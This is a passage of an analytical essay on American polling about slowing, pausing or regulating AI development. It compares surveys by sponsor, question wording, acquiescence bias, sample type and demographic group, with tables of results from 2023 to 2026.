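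AIPI's questions probably make guardrails look better than they would in practice. AIPI says the survey's central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three choices above, as worded in the AIPI toplines, contain no counterargument to guardrails. The description of guardrails doesn't mention costs to companies, delays or the risk that the rules will fail. It also says guardrails would prevent AI from evading human control, though AIPI notes that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem. A voter who believed the description would expect guardrails to provide most of the safety of a ban while keeping the benefits of better AI.

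More voters would probably have chosen the ban if the question had mentioned the risk that guardrails might not work. The share who would have done so is unclear, but reasonable guesses at the lower and upper limits are the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails and the 63% who chose one over no regulation.

Another result from the same survey suggests that many voters want the guardrails to come first. When AIPI asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. That policy is hard to distinguish from a conditional pause. Yet 66% chose guardrails over the temporary ban, so at least 48% of voters gave both answers. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could explain some of the agreement. But the two policies also differ. The ban would immediately make it a crime to build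 anything more powerful than today's AI, while the other policy would restrict a company only when it came close to building AI smarter than humans. Many people may support committing to a future stop while opposing one now.

### Who paid, and which results survive

Sponsors can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote its own questionnaire, and advocates use the results. In AIPI's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, calls them "our polling" and cites them as a reason to pass AI legislation now. The policy that won every comparison in the June survey was the one these groups favour. AIPI reports that in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. That was a useful check on the panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the repeat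 couldn't reveal a problem with the questions themselves.

Other advocates also choose questions that suit them. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by a progressive campaign group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, with biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Some 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The next question in the published results is about making companies prove that their systems are safe before release, so respondents had probably just been thinking about bioweapons when they answered it.

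The technology industry asks about different things. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, reported that 69% of voters consider one national standard for AI development important for helping start-ups compete with larger firms. It also reported that 55% of Americans are optimistic about the impact of AI tools, and that 49% want Congress to make decisions on AI policy, compared with 17% for the president. Like Verasight's question about a pause, the question about a national standard gives respondents an attractive reason to agree. None of the three results shows whether people want AI slowed, since a voter could want one national standard that is strict.

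Public First, a research company, asked Americans about a range of AI policies. More people called the policy a bad idea than a good one in only three cases: banning new AI research, introducing a new tax on using AI models, and increasing government funding for AI research. When asked to choose, 43% preferred keeping the United States at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead.

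The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours rapid innovation, published these results in May 2024. In discussing the poll, its Center for Data Innovation argued that the United States must stay at the frontier of AI. ITIF (2024) also highlighted that 60% of Americans wanted the government to be cautious about making new AI laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Caution seems to be popular in general, since voters told Fox News they wanted a careful approach to developing AI and told Public First they wanted a careful approach to regulating it.

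The Public First results are weaker evidence against a pause than they appear. A ban on "new research into AI" would cover a hospital studying how to detect tumours, while the pauses in other polls would cover only the most powerful systems. The results are also more than two years old, and judgements of AI have become more negative since 2025. But they show that a sponsor with different priorities can find a question on which more respondents reject caution than favour it. The mention of China probably had a large effect, but it isn't enough by itself to reverse the result. The Fox News question that Balara reports also mentioned China, and respondents still favoured caution by a wide margin.

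| Poll | Who ran or sponsored it | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | University | Four courses for AI companies | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Verasight, 2025 | Polling company, for itself | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause | Rate an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds support |
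| AIPI, June 2026 | AIPI, whose allies campaign for AI legislation | Guardrails or a temporary ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban |
| Gallup, 2025 | Gallup and a group promoting American competitiveness | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Balara, December 2025 | Fox News | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
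| ITIF, 2024 | Think tank favouring innovation | Stay at the frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if China leads | 43% frontier, 35% responsible |

Results that go against a sponsor's interests deserve extra weight. Gallup's partner in its survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded to strengthen America's technological position against rivals such as China. The group had little reason to want speed to look unpopular, yet 80% chose the rules over speed, including 79% of Republicans. Similarly, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, only 30% of adults would rule out superhuman AI forever, although a higher number would have been more useful to the institute.

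News organisations with no obvious stake in AI policy have found the same preference for care over speed. In a Harris poll for Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later, and 23% wanted it quickly, even with mistakes along the way. The wording favours the slow option, because few people will choose an option that mentions mistakes. In May 2026 Fox News found that voters consider AI regulation urgent and rank safeguards ahead of innovation.

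Most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. This was the finding in polls by a university, news organisations, advocates of regulation and a group that wants the United States to win the technology race with China. The main exception is ITIF's question, in which developing AI responsibly meant letting China lead. The evidence that people support slowing AI as a goal in itself comes mainly from the Quinnipiac and CBS polls. Neither sponsor has much to gain from the answer, but two polls from the same month can't show whether that support will last.

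The evidence that most Americans want AI paused or banned is weaker. Polls by sponsors with different interests found that about two-thirds would support a temporary pause when offered no alternative. But in both polls that offered a milder option and reported the shares, less than a third chose to stop, and even the Future of Life Institute's survey found only 30% in favour of never building superhuman AI.

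## How much does the wording change the answer?

Adding reasons for or against a pause to a poll question seems to change support by only a few points. Changing how drastic the proposal is, or which alternatives people can compare it with, can change support by 20 points or more. But few of the large effects come from experiments, and two polls can differ by several points even when their wording is identical.

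### Reasons for and against a pause

On 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they supported one. In the question, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It found that 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

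That question gave only one side of the argument. To see whether this had raised support, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment from 7 to 11 April, in which it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings:

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The pause alone, with no reasons | 57% | 22% |
| The original wording, with the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original wording plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened beneficial research | 60% | 20% |

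Some later summaries give 58% for the first wording. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. That is the best guess from these results, but with only about 333 people per wording, chance alone can produce a gap of about 7.5 points between two groups. The original wording got four points more support than the plain one, so the true effect of mentioning the letter could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 11 points.

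The original wording got 69% support on 3 April and 61% a week later. That drop is twice the largest gap between the three wordings, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Some support may have faded as the letter dropped out of the news. The second poll also covered adult citizens rather than all adults, though these groups overlap heavily.

The questions before the one about a pause also differed. In the second poll, people had already considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. Support for a pause fell, though one would expect this to raise it. YouGov's question about AI ending the human race also followed different questions in the two polls, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned both times. So question order is a poor explanation for the fall. Even so, an eight-point difference between two polls isn't enough to show that their wording matters.

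The order of the questions also limits what the experiment can show. Even the group that read no reasons for a pause had just been asked whether AI could end humanity, so they may already have had the risks in mind without reading a letter about them. Reasons could have a larger effect in a poll that asks about the pause first.

All three wordings also described the same mild policy, a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. None specified who would enforce it or included an alternative. The critics' reply mentioned benefits to the economy and society in general, but not competition with China or anything the respondent might lose. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to a longer pause or a stronger argument against one.

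Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral wording later that month. It told 2,444 adults that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and it attributed the opposing view to other technology leaders instead of critics. In this poll, 51% favoured a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option and YouGov didn't, but that can't account for most of the difference in support. About 20% of YouGov's respondents took no side when they read both sides' reasons, compared with 24% of Rethink Priorities'. Among those who took a side, support was 75% in YouGov's poll and 67% in Rethink Priorities'. The neutral option could explain most of that gap only if mainly supporters chose it while opponents who would otherwise have been unsure made up their minds.

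The remaining difference could come from the wording or from the sample. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the population. When it asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Since the Rethink Priorities respondents were not generally hostile to restricting AI, the wording is a somewhat more likely reason for their lower support for a pause. The 15-point gap in support for regulation is also another case in which nearly identical questions produced very different results.

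Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report a third comparison, from a mid-2023 survey. When the question gave the signatories' fears, 69.1% supported a pause. When it gave only the critics' argument about the benefits of AI research, 65.9% still did. If the same people answered both questions, some will have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so the effect of the critics' argument may be larger than three points.

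### People who agree with both sides

Those two figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes how the survey put two opposite statements to 1,099 adults: "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". Asking both makes it possible to estimate acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

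According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% agreed with the first statement and 37% with the second. The statements contradict each other, but the figures add up to 108%, so at least about 8% of respondents must have agreed with both.

People who agree with everything raise the first figure. They also lower the share who reject the second statement, which was 63%. If the bias is equally strong for both statements, averaging the two shares cancels it out:

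$$\frac{71 + (100 - 37)}{2} = 67\%$$

Acquiescence bias therefore added about four points, and after correcting for it, two-thirds still favour regulation that slows AI. The correction assumes that people understood both statements. Rejecting the second means disagreeing with opposition to regulation that slows AI, and some people probably lost track of what they were agreeing to, so some of the contradictory answers probably came from confusion rather than acquiescence bias.

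Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, make the same correction with averages. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the supporting statement averaged 4.90 and the opposing one 3.40. Reversing the second score gives 8 − 3.40 = 4.60, and averaging that with 4.90 gives 4.75. The correction lowers the average by 0.15 points, but it remains well above the midpoint of 4.

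The 71% should also be corrected for leaving out people without an opinion. In the same survey, 19% were unsure about the pace of AI. If as many had no opinion on regulation, the 71% would be 58% of all adults, and the corrected 67% would be 54%. Leaving out people without an opinion would raise the result by 13 points, about three times as much as acquiescence bias does.

This also explains most of the gap between two AIMS results: 71% of respondents agreed with regulation that slows AI development, but 49% thought development was too fast. The 49% is a share of all respondents. Among those with an opinion on the pace, it was 60%, which removes 11 points of the 22-point gap. Correcting the 71% for acquiescence removes another four. The remaining seven points probably reflect people who think the pace is fine but would accept slower development to get regulation. Quinnipiac's September 2026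 poll also showed signs of a similar group.

Agree-or-disagree statements also hardly distinguish between support for mild and drastic policies, and the correction doesn't fix this. In the AIMS survey, banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66, and a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI averaged 4.64. Both are only about a quarter of a point below regulation that slows AI, and none of the statements about bans had an opposite to correct it. Voters showed a much clearer preference in 2026, when the AI Policy Institute made them choose between guardrails and a temporary ban. Guardrails won by 66% to 21%.

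Bullock and colleagues used separate statements to capture mixed preferences instead of forcing people to pick one position. This method works well for finding out which policies people would tolerate but poorly for finding out which one they want.

### Supporting AI while wanting it slower

Most Americans want slower AI development, yet Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has found that on average they support developing it further. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated system that has surveyed 11 people a day since April 2024, asking how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), the average fell from +0.99 over the first 30 days to +0.46 over the last 30.

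From 2020 to 2022, an earlier weekly survey by Jones asked how much people opposed or supported "the development of Artificial Intelligence". In April 2022 the average was 4.48 out of 7, and in 82 weeks it never fell below the midpoint.

The AIMS average for regulation that slows AI is 4.75 out of 7, which would be +0.75 on the scale of Jones's daily survey. So the average American leans towards both further development and regulation that slows it. These views are compatible because a person can want AI development to continue, but more slowly than it does now. Ruth, the bookkeeper whose AI system saves her most of every Friday, would somewhat agree with Jones's statement because she wants the system to improve. She would also agree with regulation that slows AI, because no one at her firm yet knows who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

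Jones concludes that the rapid development of AI since 2024 has "not yet" produced a desire to pause it. The daily question can't show this, since it doesn't mention a pause. In 2025, Verasight asked directly about a pause, and 67% supported it.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement, makes people appear to want more AI in Jones's survey, whereas in the AIMS survey it makes them appear to want AI slowed. If the bias is as strong in Jones's survey as in the AIMS survey, correcting for it would lower the latest average from +0.46 to about +0.31, which is still positive. Jones's survey has no opposite statement to check this against.

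An average above the midpoint also doesn't mean that most people support AI development. If 51 out of 100 people somewhat disagreed (−1) and the other 49 agreed (+2), the average would still be +0.47.

Like Rethink Priorities, Jones recruits on Prolific. About 15% of the respondents are 55 or older, compared with 38.5% of American adults. Answers differ little by age, so this skew should not affect the results much. But Prolific's users may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

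The survey is more useful for tracking change, because the wording and the source of respondents have stayed the same. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by almost a point a year. That agrees with Gallup's finding that judgements of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 Jones predicted that the average would be close to zero by December and would turn negative in 2027.

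### Choices that combine several things

In a trade-off question, a pollster asks people to choose between two things when they might want both. This avoids acquiescence bias, but the options often differ in several ways.

| Poll | Option | What it combines | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slow | Slower development, getting AI right the first time, later breakthroughs | 77% |
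| Axios Harris, 2025 | Fast | Faster development, earlier breakthroughs, mistakes along the way | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful | A careful approach, managing risks to the United States | 8 in 10 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid | Rapid development, staying ahead of countries like China | 2 in 10 |

The Axios Harris poll asked respondents to choose between slow, careful AI development and fast, careless development, so the options differ in both speed and quality. If every respondent wanted fewer mistakes and none cared about speed, all of them would choose the slow option, and the pollster would report that 100% of Americans want AI developed slowly. The actual result of 77% could therefore have occurred even if nobody wanted slower development for its own sake. Axios nevertheless introduces the result by saying that the public "would be happy to hit the brakes".

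The two Fox News options are compatible, because development can be both rapid and careful. A voter who believes American companies can manage the risks and still stay ahead of China has to choose between them. So does a voter who thinks losing the race with China is itself one of the biggest risks to the United States.

The age patterns in the two polls suggest that people were responding to more than speed. In the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most likely to choose the slow option, at 91%, compared with 74% of Generation Z, the youngest group. In the Fox News poll, Balara reports, voters under 30 were more likely to favour the careful option than voters aged 65 and over. If both questions measured a general preference for slower AI, the age pattern should have been the same in both. Older Americans may worry more than younger ones about both technology that makes mistakes and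 competition with China. One poll covered Americans in general and the other registered voters, which could also explain some of the difference.

It also matters which option comes with a stated drawback. Voters in the Fox News poll could choose care without having to accept China getting ahead. In the 2024 Public First poll, the option to develop AI responsibly included a warning that countries like China might take the lead, and only 35% chose it. The two polls differed too much in wording and date to show how much of the difference in results comes from that clause. A stated drawback doesn't always make an option unpopular, though. The slow option in the Axios Harris poll mentioned later breakthroughs, and more than three-quarters still chose it. Many people seem willing to wait longer for breakthroughs but less willing to let China get them first.

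Even a single approving word may help. A list of polls from 2023 compiled by AI Impacts, a research group, includes three results from the AI Policy Institute's work with YouGov:

| Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", rather than speed up | 82% | 8% |
| Slow down the development and use of AI, rather than speed it up | 72% | 12% |
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |

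Respondents had read brief arguments before answering the first question. Support falls by 20 points from the first position to the third, and opposition more than triples. Few people would object to work being done "deliberately," but many would object to it being "stopped." The third question also asked people whether they agreed, which should have raised support slightly, so the effect of the more drastic wording may be somewhat larger than 20 points. A campaigner could quote any of the three results as the share of Americans who want AI slowed.

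AI Impacts also lists a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, in which 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI and 35% with a message against slowing it. In an Ipsos poll, 75% thought "unchecked development of AI" was the bigger risk, and 21% thought government regulation that slows AI down was. The word "unchecked" probably raised the first figure, since even supporters of rapid progress might call development without any safeguards a risk.

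### What people think "AI" means

People can answer the same question with different things in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

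The larger difference was between people who had thought only about effects on individuals and the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance. In the first group, 62% agreed that AI has more benefits and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven writes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. The survey can't show this, because people weren't randomly assigned what to think about and they explained their answers only after giving them. Someone who dislikes AI may well mention lost jobs to justify an answer they gave for another reason. If so, the 31-point gap overstates how much answers would change if a pollster prompted everyone to think about society.

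The result is still a reason to be cautious about differences between polls. Ipsos had used the same statement earlier in 2025 and found that 42% saw more benefits and 41% saw more drawbacks. Second Raven found that only half as many people disagreed with the statement. Perhaps Second Raven offered a middle answer that Ipsos didn't, or its sample was more favourable to AI.

Assigning terms to respondents at random is a more reliable way to study what the words mean. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) did this with "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics", and tested which applications people associate with each. The experiment did not measure whether people want the technology slowed.

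Some pollsters define AI for their respondents, and the definition can itself affect the answers. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" in a poll of 805 people in January 2023. Only 9% expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts of each. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% equal amounts.

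Rethink Priorities offered more answers than Monmouth, so people who leaned slightly one way could choose something other than the middle answer. The middle answer's share fell by 27 points, but even if "more good" had gained all of them, it would have risen only from 9% to 36%. The extra answers therefore don't explain the other 12 points of the rise, or the ten-point fall in the share who expected more harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile or frightening machines. The sample may also have mattered, since Prolific's users work online.

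The AIMS survey defined "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, and its examples included virtual copies of human brains. People who have just read about copied brains may be more willing to slow AI down than people thinking about a chatbot. An experiment could measure this by showing the definition to only some respondents.

People's associations with AI can also change while a question stays the same. Jones invited people to explain their answers, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. Some of the recent fall in support may therefore come from people thinking about data centres, which few respondents mentioned in 2024.

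News coverage can emphasize some effects of AI over others, and researchers can imitate this by giving people different descriptions before they answer. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Perhaps those who already understood automation found it easier to connect lost jobs with a need for rules. The finding is about regulation in general, so it doesn't show that the same message would increase support for a pause.

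"Concern" is another word with several meanings. Nearly half of Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that they could have meant that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. People can also say they are concerned when a pollster asks but rarely think about AI otherwise. When Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said a little or not at all.

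### Answering after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a longer method, in which it explains a proposal, presents arguments on both sides, asks how convincing each one is, and only then asks for a decision. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels this way in the summer of 2025. The program removed people who failed its checks, for example by claiming to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

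One proposal would require new AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical cover. The government, or an independent organisation it approved, would run the tests. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with between 59% and 69% for each opposing argument. Afterwards, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

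The most convincing argument against testing was also the last one people read. It warned that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, and 69% found it convincing. Since 79% then voted for the proposal, at least 48% favoured testing despite finding that argument convincing. People may call an argument convincing when they mean only that it is reasonable, and a tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the ratings on both sides. The two sides differed more clearly in their "very convincing" ratings, which ranged from 33% to 47% for the supporting arguments and from 19% to 25% for the opposing ones.

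Two of the arguments were directly about speed. One was that caution is better even if it slows some innovation, and 84% found it convincing. The other was that trying to prevent every possible harm would slow AI's development and lose some of its benefits, and 60% found it convincing. So at least 44% found both convincing. A poll that presented only one of these arguments could easily make the public look more certain than it is.

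The form of the final answer also mattered. Before voting, people rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". About 70% rated it above 5, but 79% voted for it, so at least 9% of respondents voted for a proposal they had rated just tolerable or worse. In a yes-or-no question, these people are counted as supporters in the same way as enthusiastic ones.

The University of Maryland (2025) reports that majorities of both parties favoured all five domestic proposals in the survey, though they were also receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Steven Kull, the programme's director, says the public is wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. This is good evidence that support for AI regulation doesn't depend on hiding the arguments against it. We can't tell how much the arguments changed people's minds, because everyone read them before voting.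 The proposals concern testing, audits, disclosure and deepfakes, and people might react differently to balanced arguments about a pause, where the downsides are larger and harder to predict.

### Which wording choices matter most

The table ranks the wording choices by how much the results differ. The figures are estimates, and the last column shows how far to trust them.

| Wording choice | Comparison | Difference | Type of evidence |
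|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a milder alternative | Support for a temporary ban over no regulation (63%) or over guardrails (21%), AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 42 points | Same respondents |
| Making people think about society | Second Raven's two groups (62% and 31%) | Up to 31 points | Groups not random, probably too high |
| Making the proposal more drastic | "Slowly and deliberately" (82%) or "stopped or significantly slowed" (62%), in AI Impacts | 20 points | Different questions |
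| Leaving out people with no opinion | AIMS pace question (49% or 60%) | 11 points | Calculation from one survey |
| Using more neutral wording and a neutral answer | Pause with both sides' reasons in YouGov (60%) or Rethink Priorities (51%) | 9 points | Different samples |
| Asking for a vote instead of a rating | Program for Public Consultation (79% or 70%) | 9 points | Same respondents |
| Leaving out a "don't know" answer | The Economist/YouGov, May 2026 (71% or 65%) | 6 points | Different samples from one panel |
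| Asking people to agree with a statement | AIMS, before and after correction (71% or 67%) | 4 points | Same respondents |
| Adding supporters' reasons | YouGov experiment (57% or 61%) | 4 points | Random assignment, could be chance |
| Adding critics' reply | YouGov experiment (61% or 60%) | 1 point | Random assignment, could be chance |

Only the two smallest estimates come from random assignment. The order near the bottom is uncertain because YouGov's groups were too small to measure effects of a few points. The six-point and nine-point differences between separate samples are hard to attribute to wording, because answers to YouGov's original question about a pause shifted by eight points in a week though its wording stayed the same.

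The first comparison is more reliable because the AI Policy Institute put both choices to the same voters. A difference between samples therefore can't explain the 42-point gap.

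## Does the answer depend on who is asked?

In the United States, the answer depends less on who is asked than on which question is asked. Women are ten percentage points more likely than men to think AI is advancing too quickly, and Democrats are between 5 and 22 points more likely to think so than Republicans, depending on the poll. But most men, women, Democrats and Republicans give that answer. Differences between countries look larger, although the international surveys are mainly about excitement and benefits, not pace.

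### Adults, voters and volunteers

Some pollsters interview only registered voters, or only likely voters (people they expect to turn out). This usually changes the result very little. In YouGov's early May sample, 74% of adults were registered. If registered voters and other adults differ by ten points on a question, a poll of registered voters will differ from the figure for all adults by 0.26 × 10, or 2.6 points. If 60% of adults are likely voters and they differ from other adults by ten points, a poll of likely voters will differ from the figure for all adults by four points.

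Verasight warned in 2026 that polls of the general public "may understate the regulatory pressure" on politicians, because people who vote want more regulation than those who don't. That may be right, but the effect seems modest. Voters and other adults seem to agree about what AI will do to their own lives. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,741 registered voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative, or 30% of all the voters. In the same month, 31% of all adults told Pew they expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years.

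Random samples and volunteers also give similar answers about AI's overall effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains two surveys of a random-sample panel, with 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives results from YouGov's volunteers in May. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who was unsure or gave a middle answer.

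| Poll (2026) | Sample | Asked about | Positive | Negative | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Probability | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 71% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Probability | United States, next 10 years | 17% | 42% | 71% |
| YouGov, May | Opt-in | Society, long term | 25% | 51% | 67% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Probability | United States, next 10 years | 18% | 39% | 68% |

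YouGov found more optimists and more pessimists than the other polls did, but in about the same ratio. In Annenberg's summer survey, 35% said the good and bad effects would be equal and 8% weren't sure, while only 24% of YouGov's respondents were neither optimistic nor pessimistic. YouGov's wording may have made the middle answer less attractive, or people who volunteer for polls may be more opinionated. Because the polls differed in both wording and sample, we can't separate the two effects.

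The match between Pew's and Annenberg's results is also a small test of whether online panels contain too many people who are comfortable with technology. Pew Research Center weights its sample by how often people use the internet, and Annenberg doesn't list this among the traits it weights by. If an excess of frequent internet users had made the results more positive about AI, Pew's respondents should have been more negative than Annenberg's, and they weren't. Both surveys could still share a skew, because SSRS ran both and most respondents to each answered online.

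The panels' results differ more on age. In Pew's sample, between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought so, while a third of young adults thought the pace was about right, so at most 67% of young adults could have thought it was too fast.

YouGov's question had no "don't know" option, which older people would probably have used most. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people aged 65 and over weren't sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. If the same shares were unsure about the pace of AI, and half of them picked "too fast" when they had to choose, the gap between old and young would be six or seven points. The actual gap was at least 12 points. A later poll, which offered "don't know", still found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with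 18% of older adults (YouGov, 2026). So part of the age gap probably comes from YouGov's opt-in panel. Opt-in polls have been inaccurate about young adults before, so Pew's finding of little difference by age deserves more weight.

### Which Americans are more hopeful

Pew's February survey is large enough to compare groups on what they expect AI to do.

| Group | Use chatbots | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for them | Bad for them |
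|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 16% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| Republicans | 49% | 19% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Democrats | 50% | 14% | 43% | 21% | 33% |
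| Asian Americans | 70% | 30% | 24% | 41% | 20% |

Asian Americans are the clearest exception to the general pessimism about AI, but about six in ten of them also think it is advancing too quickly. The figures for this group cover only English speakers and have a margin of error of 5.6 points.

Unequal use can't explain much of the gap between men and women, since nearly the same share of each uses chatbots, though men use them more often (27% daily, compared with 20% of women). Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) tried to separate such influences in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel how strongly they opposed or supported further AI development, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then estimated how much each trait changed the answer with the others held constant.

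Women's support was 0.36 points lower than men's. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher than those who hadn't. Each step up in education added 0.08 points, so four or five steps would match the difference between men and women. Income made no clear difference to support once the researchers accounted for education and AI use. Better-off Americans may therefore be more hopeful in Pew's survey largely because they are better educated and more likely to use AI.

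Palm and colleagues also found no significant difference in support between Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, after holding constant people's trust in science and their views on how much freedom Silicon Valley should have. Those controls make the result weaker evidence that party doesn't matter. If Republicans support AI because they want companies to have more freedom, controlling for that view removes the party difference it causes.

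In the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad. Among people who hadn't used it at all, the figures were 9% and 54%. Using AI may make people like it more, but people who dislike it also avoid it. In Pew's survey, 54% of those who don't use chatbots said worry about their personal information was a major reason they don't.

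The change since the winter fits the second explanation. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share expecting harm fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users but rose from 46% to 54% among non-users. Heavy users also fell from 38% to 34% of the public, while non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If some disappointed people stopped using AI, the remaining heavy users would look more hopeful and the non-users gloomier, even if nobody changed their mind about the future. The share of all adults expecting harm fell by only two points, which could easily be chance.

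### Why young adults use AI and expect harm

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm from AI. In 2023, though, 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults, according to Gallup. By 2026, those shares were 47% and 39%. Over the last year, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

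Young people can be gloomier about AI than older people even though heavy users are more hopeful. Suppose that 43% of young people who use chatbots expect harm to society, along with 58% of those who don't. Since 66% of young people use chatbots, 48% of the whole group expect harm, as Pew found. Now suppose the figures for people aged 65 and over are 23% and 38%. Since only 23% of them use chatbots, the total is 35%, again as Pew found. In this example, users are 15 points less likely to expect harm in both age groups, but young people are still gloomier overall. This doesn't explain why young people are gloomier than older people, whether or not they use chatbots.

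Older people more often say they aren't sure, which explains some of the age gap. When unsure respondents are excluded, 52% of adults under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over expect AI to be bad for society, so the gap falls from 13 points to eight.

Jobs may be only part of the explanation for the rest, because other topics divide young and old more. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of those 65 and over. The figures were 67% and 35% for the environment, 53% and 25% for household utility bills, 51% and 29% for education, and 53% and 32% for the creative arts. The age groups differ little on privacy, because most people of every age worry about it.

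Young adults were less likely than people aged 30 to 49 to tell Annenberg they were worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours (29% compared with 44%). In YouGov's May poll, however, 60% of adults under 30 were worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on. The wording may explain the difference, since YouGov's question can also cover jobs people hope to get, not only the ones they have now. Ruth's son, who has just trained as a translator, could have no job to lose but still expect little work in his chosen career.

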